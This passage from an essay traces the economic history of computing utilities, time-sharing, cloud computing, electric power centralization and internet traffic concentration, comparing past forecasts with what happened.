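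Other forecasters expected the change sooner. In 1966 Manley Irwin, an economist who had worked at the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that people expected data centers to sell computing power to the general public "within the next decade", according to History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing*. In 1967 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that in twenty years a typical large company would be about as likely to own a computer as to own a steam-generating plant. The passage appears in *Peter Drucker on Managing Moron Computers and the Information Utility (1967)* (2016). By the end of the decade, managers at General Electric (GE), who had a financial stake in the outcome, were saying much the same.

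The idea reached the general public too. Time magazine reported that GE and another manufacturer, Control Data, were introducing systems that could link up to 500 customers to one large computer. It described a trend toward selling computing "much as a utility sells light or gas".

The fullest treatment was Douglas Parkhill's book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966). According to History of Information, Parkhill foresaw customers drawing as much computing as they needed from a supply that seemed infinite, and considered public, private, government and community utilities. He also warned, in a passage quoted by the technology blog Rough Type, that people might misuse an information utility to strangle free expression, ending in "the everlasting night of a self-perpetuating Fascism".

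That is the closest any of these forecasts comes to a single controller, and Parkhill presented it as a danger to avoid. Greenberger predicted a market with one or two sellers. McCarthy, Irwin and Drucker predicted that customers would buy computing from central suppliers, which is compatible with hundreds of competing firms.

### People who doubted it

Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, explained the alternative to the organization's trustees in November 1965. Ware (1966), in *Future Computer Technology and Its Impact*, compared a computer that RAND had built in 1953 with a new one:

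| | 1953 machine | New machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 5,000 pounds | 50 pounds |
| Volume | 300 to 400 cubic feet | One third of a cubic foot |
| Power | 40 kilowatts | 150 watts |

The new machine was also about ten times as fast and had twice the storage. Ware reported that the cost of a given amount of computing had fallen about 300-fold in ten years, and that his colleagues expected another 300-fold drop by 1975. From the early 1970s, computers would be "small, powerful, plentiful, and inexpensive". Ware thought most homes would have either a terminal connected to a central computer or a small machine of their own, and that a student's computer might be the size of a small cereal box.

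Ware didn't predict which would win, and his uncertainty was better justified than Drucker's prediction. The data that later made the utility forecasts look foolish was available before most of them appeared.

Irwin expected central data services but thought that, with few exceptions, they would not be natural monopolies. Hundreds of firms were already selling data processing, and a newcomer could lease a computer instead of buying one. He also pointed out that expensive telephone lines would keep utilities local, leaving room for many of them. The trade magazine Iron Age (1968) cautioned metalworking firms against rushing into time-sharing and losing efficiency and power.

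### Grosch's law

The economic case for large machines rested on a rule that Herbert Grosch proposed in the late 1940s, which became known as Grosch's law. Selwyn (1970), in *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, a doctoral thesis from MIT, gives it as:

computing power = C × (system cost)²

C is a constant that depends on the technology of the time. If a small computer does one unit of work, a machine at ten times the price does 10², or 100, units. Ten small machines cost the same but do only 10 units. Each unit of work therefore costs a tenth as much on the large machine, and anyone with enough customers to keep it busy could undercut the owners of small machines.

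Kenneth Knight tested the rule in the 1960s. He compared only machines introduced in the same year, so that improvements in technology would not distort the results. He found exponents higher than two, about 2.5 for scientific work and 3.1 for commercial work. By those figures, the machine at ten times the price would do about 316 units of scientific work or 1,260 of commercial work.

Selwyn then asked whether other expenses, such as staff, cards and air conditioning, cancelled the advantage. In data from 1,039 federal government computer installations, total operating expenses rose with the 0.77 power of the machine's rent, so a machine with ten times the rent had only about 5.8 times the total expenses. Combined with Grosch's law, this implies that computing power rises with about the 2.6 power of total spending, so ten times the spending would buy roughly 400 times the computing.

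One weakness of these results is that they measure the prices customers paid, which manufacturers set. Selwyn thought enough manufacturers were competing to rule out pricing policy as the cause of the pattern. But IBM had 74 percent of the computer market in 1967, and its nearest rival had 5 percent. If IBM priced its large machines attractively, that alone could have produced much of the pattern.

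The other weakness is that customers didn't seem to believe the results. If large machines were so much cheaper to use, firms should have been sharing them, yet the overwhelming majority of computers were fairly small. Selwyn examined almost 10,000 computers at manufacturing firms and concluded that users did act as if large machines were more economical. Selwyn found no evidence that even the largest machine on the market had reached the most efficient size. But few of the installations used time-sharing, so the data showed that firms with more work tended to choose bigger computers and could not show that two firms would be willing to share one.

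In *Grosch's Law Re-revisited* (1985), Phillip Ein-Dor found that Grosch's law still roughly held among computers of the same type, such as mainframes, but not between types. The cheapest way to do a job was to use the least powerful type of computer that could handle it. Two years later, Haim Mendelson concluded that larger machines didn't lower the cost per unit of computing at all. The law had probably stopped being useful for choosing computers by the late 1970s, after small machines with a different cost structure came on the market.

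### Why sharing lost its advantage

The utility could have failed even if Grosch's law had stayed true, because customers also had to pay for the telephone line. Suppose a job costs $1 on a large central machine, plus $2 for the line, and $10 on the customer's own small machine. Now let computing become 300 times cheaper in ten years, as Ware reported, while line charges fall by half:

| Cost of one job | At the start | Ten years later |
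| --- | --- | --- |
| Central machine | $1.00 | $0.003 |
| Telephone line | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Total for central supply | $3.00 | $1.00 |
| Customer's own machine | $10.00 | $0.03 |

The central machine is still ten times as efficient, but it now saves three cents a job and the line costs a dollar. The customer's own machine would be cheaper even if it sat idle nine tenths of the time, which would raise its cost to about 33 cents a job. The exception is a long calculation that needs few messages back and forth, because the line charge matters less.

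*History of Computer Communications* reports that line charges made time-sharing unprofitable beyond about a hundred miles. A utility confined to that radius could not become a national monopoly, or even sign up enough customers to use the full capacity of the largest machines.

Time-sharing also used more of the computer's capacity than its inventors had expected. McCarthy called this underestimate the major technical error of his 1959 ideas and said in 1983 that he still did not understand where all the computer time went. Part of the problem was that programmers preferred adding features to removing inefficiencies. On one system at Stanford, opening a file took longer the more files were already open. When the laboratory bought a machine five times as fast, the new machine could not serve five times as many people equally well.

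The most ambitious shared system was Multics, which MIT, GE and Bell Laboratories began building in the mid-1960s as a prototype of the computer utility. It ran years late, and Bell Laboratories withdrew in 1969. IBM struggled too. Its time-sharing computer, the System/360 Model 67, was incompatible with the rest of the 360 line, although compatibility was one of the main reasons to buy a 360. McCarthy thought that both MIT and IBM had wandered into a "swamp of over-elaboration", though he expected others to disagree. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, two of the Bell Laboratories programmers who had worked on Multics, later wrote Unix, a much simpler system for a small computer.

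Meanwhile, a separate market for small computers had developed. Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-8, a minicomputer introduced in 1965, sold for about $18,000, when a large time-shared system cost millions. Between 1968 and 1972, ninety-one new companies introduced minicomputers. A laboratory or factory could now buy a computer for one purpose and run it continuously.

The microprocessor, which Intel began selling in 1971, fit a computer's central processor on one chip. Designing the chip and equipping a factory cost a great deal, but each additional copy was cheap. Economies of scale now came from manufacturing millions of small machines rather than from using one big one. Grosch's law compared a large computer with a small one but did not account for how many of each would be made.

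In 1975, hobbyists could buy the Altair, a microprocessor-based computer kit, for about $400. Spreadsheet software, which developers could sell without persuading a computer utility to offer it, gave businesses a reason to buy small computers from 1979. IBM introduced its own personal computer in 1981. Langlois (2021) emphasizes in *Disintermediation* that much of this industry's progress came from entrepreneurs and decentralized learning.

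### Why people wanted their own computers

Selwyn listed several reasons besides cost that firms avoided sharing computers. Managers worried about the security of data held on someone else's machine. They wanted a computer to be available whenever they needed it, which an outside supplier might not guarantee. Owning a computer brought prestige. Computing was also a small part of most firms' total expenses, so they had little reason to save money by sharing a machine with other companies, some of which might be competitors.

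Switching was also expensive. Selwyn estimated that perhaps more than 100,000 different computer applications were in use, and that almost every one was unique to some degree. A program written for one type of machine usually wouldn't run on another, so a firm that had paid for a custom payroll program would keep using the same machine for years, even if a utility offered cheaper computing.

Some people had political reasons for wanting more control. *Interactive Computing* (2025), a history of the personal computer's links to the counterculture, describes Lee Felsenstein, a Berkeley engineer with a background in radical politics. In the 1970s he worked on Community Memory, a bulletin board with public terminals around the San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone could walk in and use a computer at Bob Albrecht's People's Computer Company in Menlo Park. Both men later had direct ties to the early personal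 computer industry.

But Community Memory ran on terminals. Its users wanted access to a computer and a say in how people used it, neither of which necessarily requires owning one. Countercultural ideas probably influenced who built the first personal computers more than how many companies bought them. Most firms that wanted control had more practical motives, such as getting the payroll out on time.

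### The rise and fall of the time-sharing industry

The utility forecasters did foresee a real industry. In 1966, about 800 "service bureaus" sold computing to other companies, according to History of Computer Communications. Their revenue was $650 million and growing 40 percent a year. Most of that revenue came from ordinary batch work. Time-sharing brought in only about $20 million, but Business Week projected that it would reach $2.5 billion within five years. Sales would have had to multiply by more than two and a half every year to reach that figure.

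Investors were just as hopeful. Shares in University Computing, a Dallas company, rose from $1.50 to $155 in three years. Then interest rates rose in early 1969, the technology boom collapsed, and many young computer companies had to sell themselves or close.

GE had planned around the forecast. Its managers believed that they held about 40 percent of the time-sharing market and that time-sharing might eventually make up three quarters of the computer market. If so, GE could become a giant just by keeping its share. In 1970 it sold the rest of its computer business to Honeywell but kept its time-sharing operation in the United States and Canada. That operation had never made a profit, and GE had been offered as much as $200 million for it.

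For a while, that decision looked better than most retellings suggest. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolescent. The time-sharing industry lasted almost two decades. Someone judging the forecasts in 1975 would have found a substantial business selling metered computing over wires, and might reasonably have called the forecasters half right.

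Antitrust law also limited who could become the utility. The most obvious candidates were IBM, which dominated computers, and AT&T, which owned most of the telephone network. Both had signed antitrust settlements in 1956. IBM had to run its service bureau as a separate company, and AT&T had to stay out of most unregulated businesses. The government sued IBM again in January 1969, and later that year IBM announced that it would charge separately for software and services, which opened a market for independent software companies. It is hard to know whether one giant utility would have appeared without these restrictions. The cost of telephone lines would still have been a problem for IBM, but less of one for AT&T.

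The personal computer didn't end concentration either. IBM's 74 percent share in 1967 implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,500. By the late 1990s, Microsoft supplied about 95 percent of operating systems for personal computers with Intel-compatible processors, which implies an index above 9,000. The markets are not strictly comparable, since one covers whole computers and the other covers one piece of software. Still, as computing moved to people's desks, operating systems became more concentrated than the mainframe business had ever been. Greenberger was right that the enormous fixed cost of software could favor a monopoly, but he didn't expect the monopolist to sell its software on disks.

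### Central supply returns

In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers over the internet by the hour. Customers of this and similar services, soon called "cloud computing", usually get a virtual machine, a program that behaves like a separate computer. This arrangement fits McCarthy's definition of time-sharing almost exactly, because each customer seems to have sole control of a computer, which need not be the same as the physical machine it runs on.

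Cheap communications let suppliers reach customers beyond the hundred-mile radius that had confined the old utilities. Common processors and operating systems, many with designs derived from Unix, made it easier to move a program to someone else's machine. A large supplier could also save money by pooling the workloads of customers who were busy at different times.

Suppose 100 companies each need 10 servers on average, with a standard deviation of 10. To cover demand up to two standard deviations above its average, each company must buy 30 servers, for a total of 3,000. If their needs vary independently, a shared supplier faces an average total demand of 1,000 servers with a standard deviation of 100, so it can offer the same protection with 1,200. The saving shrinks if the companies are busy at the same time, as online shops are in December.

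This advantage has little to do with Grosch's law. A cloud data center holds thousands of fairly ordinary servers rather than one giant computer, and those servers use descendants of the microprocessors that put the time-sharing companies out of business.

In the third quarter of 2025, businesses spent about $107 billion on cloud infrastructure, according to the market research firm Synergy Research Group, and that spending was growing by more than a quarter a year. Amazon had about 29 percent of the market, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. If no other supplier had more than 4 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was between about 1,400 and 1,600, which American regulators class as moderately concentrated. Together the three companies had more than 60 percent of sales, but the index was much lower than IBM's share alone would have produced in 1967.

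Greenberger had named communication companies, computer companies and "big computer users" as likely owners of the information utility. The last guess was a very good one, because Amazon was a retailer that had become skilled at running computers for itself, and Google had done the same for its search engine.

### Which parts were wrong and which were early

The forecasts with deadlines did badly:

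| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time-sharing is the dominant way to use computers (McCarthy) | 1965 | Stanford's undergraduate computing switched in 1976, and most other schools later |
| Three quarters of computers can time-share (GE) | 1970 | Almost certainly missed, since most IBM machines lacked the necessary features until the mid-1970s |
| Data centers sell computing to the general public (Irwin) | 1976 | Businesses and universities bought it, but few households did |
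| Large companies seldom own a computer (Drucker) | 1987 | Large companies owned more computers than ever |
| Online service is as common as the telephone (Greenberger) | 2000 | About 42 percent of American households had internet access, and about 94 percent had a telephone |

Greenberger's forecast, made 36 years ahead, was the best of them. Its timing was off by perhaps a decade. People did end up shopping, banking and trading shares online, but most of them went online with computers they owned.

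The most serious mistake in the utility forecasts was the assumption that central supply would replace ownership. Drucker and GE assumed this because they thought of computing as a fixed amount of work to be done in one place or the other. As computing became cheaper, people found far more uses for it, and both ownership and central supply grew. People now own billions of phones and laptops and also rely on data centers, often for the same task.

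McCarthy (1972) described homes with terminals connected to a shared computer, through which people could read any publication, compare prices and book flights. He expected terminals to be available for $500 to $1,000 by 1975. He intended this central computer to spread power over what people could publish, and imagined a high school student competing with The New Yorker. He also wanted laws to prevent monopolies. When he annotated the paper in 2000, he marked many of its services as having arrived, but added that he "did not anticipate the PC".

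Predictions about the number of suppliers are harder to grade. Greenberger's prediction of one or two giants was wrong for the time-sharing era, when hundreds of firms competed. Today's three large cloud companies are much closer to what he predicted, though they came four decades later and still have many competitors.

The forecasts were therefore early about metered central supply, wrong about the deadlines and the end of private ownership, and somewhere in between in predicting one or two suppliers. Calling them a complete failure made sense in 1990, but by 2026 it requires a somewhat selective reading of the record. The case supports part of the critics' second premise. Experts with good data were overconfident about how soon and how completely computing would become centralized. The case doesn't show that a technology stays dispersed once it has dispersed.

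### Leavitt and Whisler on management

Some forecasters also expected computers to centralize authority within companies. In *Management in the 1980's*, a 1958 article in the Harvard Business Review, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted that what they called "information technology" would lead large companies to recentralize. Many companies had delegated decisions to middle managers because senior executives could not process enough information to make them. If computers removed that limit, the executives could take the decisions back. Most middle managers would have more routine jobs with less status, while a few would move up into the top group.

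Leavitt and Whisler's argument didn't depend on where the computer was or who owned it. A company could rent time from a utility and still let its branch managers make the decisions, or it could give every employee a personal computer and use the network to monitor them. So the failure of the utility forecasts doesn't settle whether Leavitt and Whisler were right.

Later studies had mixed results. Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer argued in 1993 that the effect of computers on the number of middle managers depended on who already had authority. Top managers who controlled both the organization and its computing tended to use computers to reduce that number, but it tended to grow where authority was dispersed.

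Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied manufacturing firms in the United States and Europe in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (2014). They found that plant managers tended to have more independence when software gave them better information, because they could solve problems without asking headquarters. Managers tended to have less independence in firms with internal networks, which made it easier to ask headquarters. These are correlations, and firms that already trusted their plant managers may have bought different software.

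Leavitt and Whisler considered what computers would do for the person at the top but gave too little weight to what the same information would do for everyone below. A company usually installs technology for both at the same time.

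## How electricity centralized generation and dispersed use

Drucker based his forecast about computers on a comparison with electricity, which most companies had stopped generating for themselves long before 1967. But people also cite electricity as a decentralizing technology, because it put a motor on every machine and a socket in every room. Both descriptions are accurate, because generation became centralized while use became dispersed. Between about 1890 and 1930, American utilities took over most electricity generation and moved it into large central stations. During the same period, factories replaced a single steam engine with many small motors that workers could run separately.

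### From private plants to central stations

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began supplying part of lower Manhattan in September 1882. Its low-voltage direct current could travel only a short distance, so early stations served a few blocks each. Many factories, hotels and office buildings had "isolated plants", private generators that served only their owners.

Large mills had little reason to buy power at first. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982) reports that in 1891 a steam engine of 5 to 10 horsepower burned 7 to 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while an engine a hundred times as powerful could need as little as 1.5 pounds. A print shop could therefore save money by replacing its small engine with a motor and buying electricity, but a mill with a large engine usually couldn't.

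Devine's figures imply that utilities' share of American generating capacity fell from 47 percent in 1899 to 40 percent in 1907, as private generation grew faster, and then rose to 77 percent by 1929. Anyone who extrapolated from the first eight years would have predicted that generation would become more dispersed.

His figures also show where factories got the power to drive their machines:

| Year | Engines and water wheels driving machines directly | Motors using the factory's own electricity | Motors using purchased electricity |
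| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 1909 | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| 1919 | 47% | 23% | 30% |
| 1929 | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| 1939 | 14% | 31% | 55% |

These are shares of capacity, and they somewhat overstate how much of the work motors did, because a factory with a motor on every machine needs more total horsepower than one with a single engine. Still, in thirty years utilities went from supplying almost none of the power for factory machinery to about half of it.

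Factories didn't give up their own generators, though. Manufacturers had 16 percent of the country's generating capacity in 1902 and 19 percent in 1929. The decline in private generation was mostly among railroads, mines, farms and service businesses, whose combined share fell from 43 percent to less than 4 percent.

### Why one large plant was cheaper

Samuel Insull, Edison's former private secretary, took over the Chicago Edison Company in 1892. His strategy was to use bigger machines and choose customers carefully.

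The bigger machines were steam turbines. Insull (1916) told engineers at Yale, in *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution*, that the president of General Electric wanted to sell him a 1,000-kilowatt turbine. Insull thought that was too small to be worth trying and asked for 5,000 kilowatts. General Electric took the risk of building it and Insull the risk of installing it. He later scrapped his first four turbines for 12,000-kilowatt machines, at a cost of more than $1 million, and thought the change paid for itself in about three years. By 1915 his largest unit produced 35,000 kilowatts, and the company's coal use had fallen from about seven pounds per kilowatt-hour in 1900 to 2.7.

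A huge turbine is useful only if its electricity can reach enough customers. Alternating current made that possible because a station could send it at high voltage to distant substations, which converted it for local use. Insull's company began doing this in 1897.

The choice of customers mattered because a utility has to build enough capacity for its busiest moment, and that capacity earns nothing while it stands idle. Engineers measure how well a utility uses its capacity by the load factor:

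load factor = average load ÷ maximum load

In a lecture to students in about 1898, published in Scientific American Supplement as *The Development Of The Central Station*, Insull gave load factors of about 7 percent for a haberdasher's shop, 25 percent for a large dry goods store, 35 percent for customers who ran motors and 48 percent for an all-night restaurant. A haberdasher's shop and an all-night restaurant with the same maximum load needed the same amount of equipment, but the restaurant bought almost seven times as much electricity. Since interest on the equipment was the largest cost, Insull thought customers who used power for long hours should pay less per unit.

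He also looked for customers whose busiest hours differed, an effect he called diversity. Suppose a town has a factory, a streetcar line and a district of shops and homes with electric lighting. Their demand in kilowatts, in four six-hour periods, is:

| Customer | Morning | Afternoon | Evening | Night | Capacity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
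| Streetcars | 700 | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lighting | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| All three together | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 2,000 |

The town needs 3,000 kilowatts of capacity with separate plants but only 2,000 with a shared one. Average demand is 1,400 kilowatts either way, so sharing raises the load factor from 47 to 70 percent.

Now suppose small plants cost $150 per kilowatt and burn six pounds of coal per kilowatt-hour, while a large turbine station costs $100 per kilowatt and burns three pounds. The separate plants cost $450,000 and burn about 100 tons of coal a day. The shared station costs $200,000 and burns about 50 tons. A utility could spend much of the difference on wires and still undercut the private plants. The computer utilities of the 1960s hoped for similar savings from pooling, but the cost of the line offset them.

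Insull applied the same reasoning to the whole country. He estimated that if the settled parts of the United States did all their work electrically, the separate peaks would add up to about 70 million horsepower, but the combined peak would be only 47 million. That is a saving of a third, though he didn't subtract the cost of the lines needed to connect everyone. He called small-scale private generation "an economic waste" and thought a regulator might one day order people to stop it. He was not a neutral judge, since his company would have gained their business.

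Lower costs let Insull cut his rates, which attracted more customers with different busy hours. According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago, he had a virtual monopoly on central-station service in the city within ten years of arriving. But by his own estimate, he had only 46 percent of the possible power business in 1916. His company's business came to 338,000 kilowatts, while Chicago's isolated plants had 264,500 and the steam railroads 125,700.

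Few owners wanted to throw away a working power plant, so utilities did better with new factories and with small firms that had never been able to afford one. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and installed them for free. Insull liked to say, "The junk pile is our most valuable asset." In 1910 his company bought ten isolated plants in the countryside north of Chicago and scrapped nine of them, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog.

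### A motor on each machine

Before electricity, factories had their own centralized power systems. One steam engine or water wheel turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran down from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop work in the whole building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

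At first, electricity changed very little of this. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factory owners, starting in about 1883, replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s, some factories began giving each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A few put a separate motor on every machine, which was called "unit drive". Unit drive became the most common arrangement only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first factory motor.

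Unit drive was delayed partly because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's maximum load, while a motor shared by a group could be smaller than the combined maximum because the machines didn't all peak at once. Insull's power stations benefited from the same diversity of demand. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor.

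The U.S. Government Printing Office compared the electricity used by presses with individual motors (unit drive) and presses driven by one motor through shared shafting (group drive). With all thirteen presses running, group drive used 0.553 watt-hours per impression and unit drive used 0.485. With only five running, group drive used more than 0.83 because the motor still had to turn all the shafting, while unit drive still used 0.485.

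Energy savings were a minor benefit, since energy for driving machines was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, and halving it would lower total costs by at most 1.5 percent. Rearranging the machines mattered far more. Without shafts, a factory could place machines in the order of the work and move materials with overhead cranes. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarized reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same workers and floor space. The reports came from manufacturers who had chosen to electrify, so the typical gain was probably smaller.

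Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.3 percent a year before 1919 and 3.1 percent afterwards. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the acceleration to a new kind of factory organized around electric power. However, large companies were also improving their management in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from electric motors. David had already used the history of electrification in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

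Unit drive gave workers and managers more control over how they used power. A worker could start, stop or slow one machine without affecting the others, and a manager could move a machine without rehanging a shaft. But a factory that bought its electricity now depended on an outside supplier, usually the only one in town. The utility could cut off the power or ask for a higher price, although it had no say in what the factory made.

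The generation of electricity became centralized while the use of it spread, and each change helped the other. Central stations gave small firms cheap power without the expense of a generating plant, and the spread of motors gave the stations daytime customers to balance the evening demand for lighting.

### How the law limited the utilities

Insull's calculations favored ever larger systems, but the United States never had a single national electric company. One reason was that sending power over very long distances was still uneconomical in the 1930s. Another was that states began regulating utilities as regional monopolies in 1907. A utility typically got exclusive rights to a territory in return for accepting state control over its rates. Insull welcomed this arrangement and thought the waste from keeping systems separate was a greater danger than a large regulated company.

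Holding companies, which own controlling shares in other companies, extended control far beyond these territories. According to the staff of the SEC, the federal securities regulator, 16 holding company systems produced 76.4 percent of the electricity that private utilities generated between 1929 and 1932, and three of them produced 44.5 percent.

If the three largest systems were equal in size, and the next thirteen were equal to one another, the national Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 740 to 800, which American regulators today would consider unconcentrated. But a household with a single supplier faced a local index of 10,000.

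Controlling a large system took little money. If a $100 million utility raises three quarters of its capital from bonds and nonvoting shares, $12.5 million buys half of its voting shares, which is roughly enough for control. If a holding company raises that $12.5 million in the same way, about $1.6 million is enough to control it. With a second holding company above the first, about $200,000 controls the whole utility. Actual cases were nearly as extreme. In each of five holding company systems in 1931, common stock worth less than 1 percent of the system's assets gave its holders control.

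State regulators could do little about companies that operated across state lines. Some holding companies made profits of 50 to more than 300 percent on services they sold to the utilities they controlled, and customers could end up paying for this through their rates. Heavy debts also made the holding companies fragile, and 53 of them went bankrupt between 1929 and 1936.

Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. It generally limited each registered holding company to one integrated system in a single region, with exceptions for some neighboring systems. GAO (1977), the auditing agency of Congress, found that the reorganizations had reduced the companies' geographic reach and the layers of control. The technology was much the same before and after 1935, so the new limit on how many utilities a company could own came from the law. Congress removed that limit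 when it repealed the act in 2005.

The 1935 act broke up the ownership of utilities, but electricity generation continued to shift to them. By Devine's figures, utilities' share of generating capacity rose from 77 percent in 1929 to 86 percent in 1954.

In 1978 Congress opened electricity generation to more producers. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act required utilities to buy power from certain small plants, and from factories that generated it along with heat, at a price based on what the utility would otherwise have paid. Non-utility producers made about 3 percent of American electricity in 1979 and 9 percent in 1991. Many were chemical and paper manufacturers, so at first the law mainly brought back the large private plants that Insull had wanted to eliminate.

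Rooftop solar disperses generation much further. The United States passed six million solar installations in early 2026, according to the industry association SEIA's *Solar and storage provide over 90% of new power in Q1* (2026). But systems under one megawatt, which include most rooftop panels, supplied only 2.16 percent of American electricity in the first nine months of 2025 (Energy Jobline, 2025).

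Solar power is also becoming more centralized. According to the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, output from small systems grew 11 percent in 2025, to 93,000 gigawatt-hours, while output from larger plants grew 34 percent, to 296,000. The small systems' share of solar output therefore fell from about 27 percent to 24 percent. Larger plants grew faster again in the first five months of 2026, by 21.6 percent compared with 12.8 percent for small systems, according to North American Clean Energy's *During the past year renewables battery storage added 61.3 GW*. Larger plants also produce more electricity per unit of capacity. Small systems had 28.9 percent of solar capacity in September 2025, based on figures in SUN DAY Campaign's *Solar dominates for the 25th consecutive month*, but produced only about 24 percent of solar output that year.

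Most households with solar panels still need power from the utility after dark unless they have a large battery. State rules usually determine what the utility must pay for their surplus daytime power and what it may charge them for staying connected. The same panels can therefore be a good investment in one state and a poor one in another.

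## How the internet spread access and concentrated services

In the 1990s, many forecasters expected the internet to free its users from central suppliers altogether. They were right that access would spread. Less than 1 percent of the world's people were online in 1995, and roughly three quarters are now. But a few companies carry most of what those people do online. The popular internet forecasts therefore predicted too little centralization, whereas the earlier computer utility forecasts had predicted too much.

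### Design choices that dispersed control

A telephone exchange of the 1960s reserved a line for each call, so whoever ran the exchange decided which calls went through. In packet switching, the sending computer cuts a message into small packets and labels each with its destination. Each computer along the way reads the label and passes the packet on, using another line if one fails. The receiving computer puts the packets back in order.

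*Predicting the future* describes how the engineer Paul Baran proposed a mesh of unmanned computers that would forward messages this way, when most networks were hierarchical. Baran wanted a network that no attack could destroy. He also wanted to tell the Soviets about it, so that they would understand America's ability to strike back and could build their own.

Ownership of the internet spread because of its open protocols, the published rules by which computers exchange data. Baran's mesh design didn't guarantee this, since one company could have owned every computer in the mesh. Any network that followed the protocols could join without buying a license. People also didn't need permission to offer new services. Tim Berners-Lee released the World Wide Web in 1991 without needing a telephone company's approval, whereas a new service on CompuServe, a commercial online network, needed CompuServe's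 agreement.

Some functions stayed central by necessity. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (Nottingham, 2023, RFC 9518) gives the example of domain names. A web address has to lead to the same place for everyone, so somebody has to keep a single master list. ICANN, an international body, oversees that list.

### Forecasts of lasting decentralization

Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database* contains more than 4,200 statements that 1,000 people made between 1990 and 1995. In one from 1994, George Gilder predicted that within ten years broadcasting hierarchies would give way to peer networks with "no center at all". In a book excerpt from the same year, he predicted that microelectronics would break up all the monopolies of industrial society and undermine every totalitarian regime. Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of MIT's Media Lab, listed "decentralizing"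 first among four qualities that he said would make the digital age triumph.

Esther Dyson, an industry analyst, wrote in 1995 that "the Internet does not support monopolies" because customers who disliked a product could easily find another. She concluded that Microsoft would make a lot of money from the new market but no monopoly profits, and that the government should leave it alone.

The most famous text of this kind, *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996), is about governments. It protested an American law that punished indecency online. Barlow told the governments of the industrial world, "You have no sovereignty where we gather," and denied that they had any means of enforcement worth fearing. The text mentions companies mainly as "increasingly obsolete information industries" that wanted laws to protect them. Barlow's side won in 1997, when the Supreme Court,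 part of a government whose authority he had rejected, struck down the indecency rules. Elsewhere, governments have been able to enforce their will. China blocks foreign sites, and Iran has repeatedly shut off most of its people's access.

A database of quotations can't show how common these opinions were, because researchers chose what to include. But in *Wired Words*, a skeptical essay from the mid-1990s, Surman complained of a sense of consensus about the coming revolution in magazines from *Wired* to *Ladies' Home Journal*.

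### People who expected central control

The skeptics mostly worried about the companies that owned the wires. The Nation's *This Is the First Article We Ever Published About the Internet* reprints parts of a 1993 article in which Kevin Cooke and Dan Lehrer warned that privatization would let AT&T and Time Warner "call the shots". John Monberg, a graduate student, wrote a year later that the tendency toward monopoly was "already clear". He expected conglomerates to control the single wire into each home and charge prices that would make universal access very expensive.

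Others worried about Microsoft. Donna Hoffman, a marketing professor, feared that Microsoft and other large companies would build toll booths along the information highway. In late 1994, rival online services were alarmed that Microsoft would build access to its own service, the Microsoft Network, into Windows 95, according to a newspaper report in the Elon collection.

People inside Microsoft were alarmed about the Web in May 1995. *The Web is the Next Platform* (Slivka, 2017) reproduces a memo Slivka wrote there that month, warning that developers might build for the Web instead of Windows. Bill Gates told his staff the same month that he had seen almost no Microsoft file formats in ten hours of browsing, according to 1995 Blog's *25 years on Bill Gates Internet Tidal Wave memo* (2020).

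The journalist Steve Steinberg was skeptical for a different reason. Elon University's *More from Steve Steinberg* quotes him in 1995 doubting that the internet would turn people into media makers and kill off commercial services such as America Online. He thought that people satisfied by reruns of "Baywatch" would neither make nor watch amateur media, and that the internet would always be harder to use than an online service. He was wrong on both counts. The old online services faded, and people made an enormous amount of amateur media, which they came to watch mainly on one company's site, YouTube.

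Several skeptics were therefore right that services would concentrate but wrong about which companies would benefit. Amazon opened its online bookshop in July 1995, Google did not exist until 1998, and Facebook did not exist until 2004. Monberg was also badly wrong about the price of access.

### What the measurements found

*Internet Inter-Domain Traffic* (Labovitz, Iekel-Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reported the first large measurement. It used router data collected between July 2007 and July 2009 from 110 internet providers, which carried an estimated share of more than a quarter of all traffic between networks. In 2007, the 150 largest of the internet's roughly 30,000 separately run networks sent 30 percent of the traffic. Two years later, the 150 largest sent more than 50 percent, and Google alone sent 5 percent.

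Total traffic roughly doubled in those two years. Traffic from the top 150 networks grew about 3.5-fold, while traffic from all the others still grew by about half. By the standards of antitrust law, traffic remained very dispersed. Google's 5 percent share added only 25 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which was below 100 in total.

The study also contains the best evidence on Gilder's peer networks, in which users' computers send files directly to one another. At five consumer internet providers, this traffic made up 40 percent of the total in 2007, so for a while he looked partly right. By 2009 its share was below 20 percent. If total traffic at those providers also doubled, people were sharing about as much as before while video from central sites grew.

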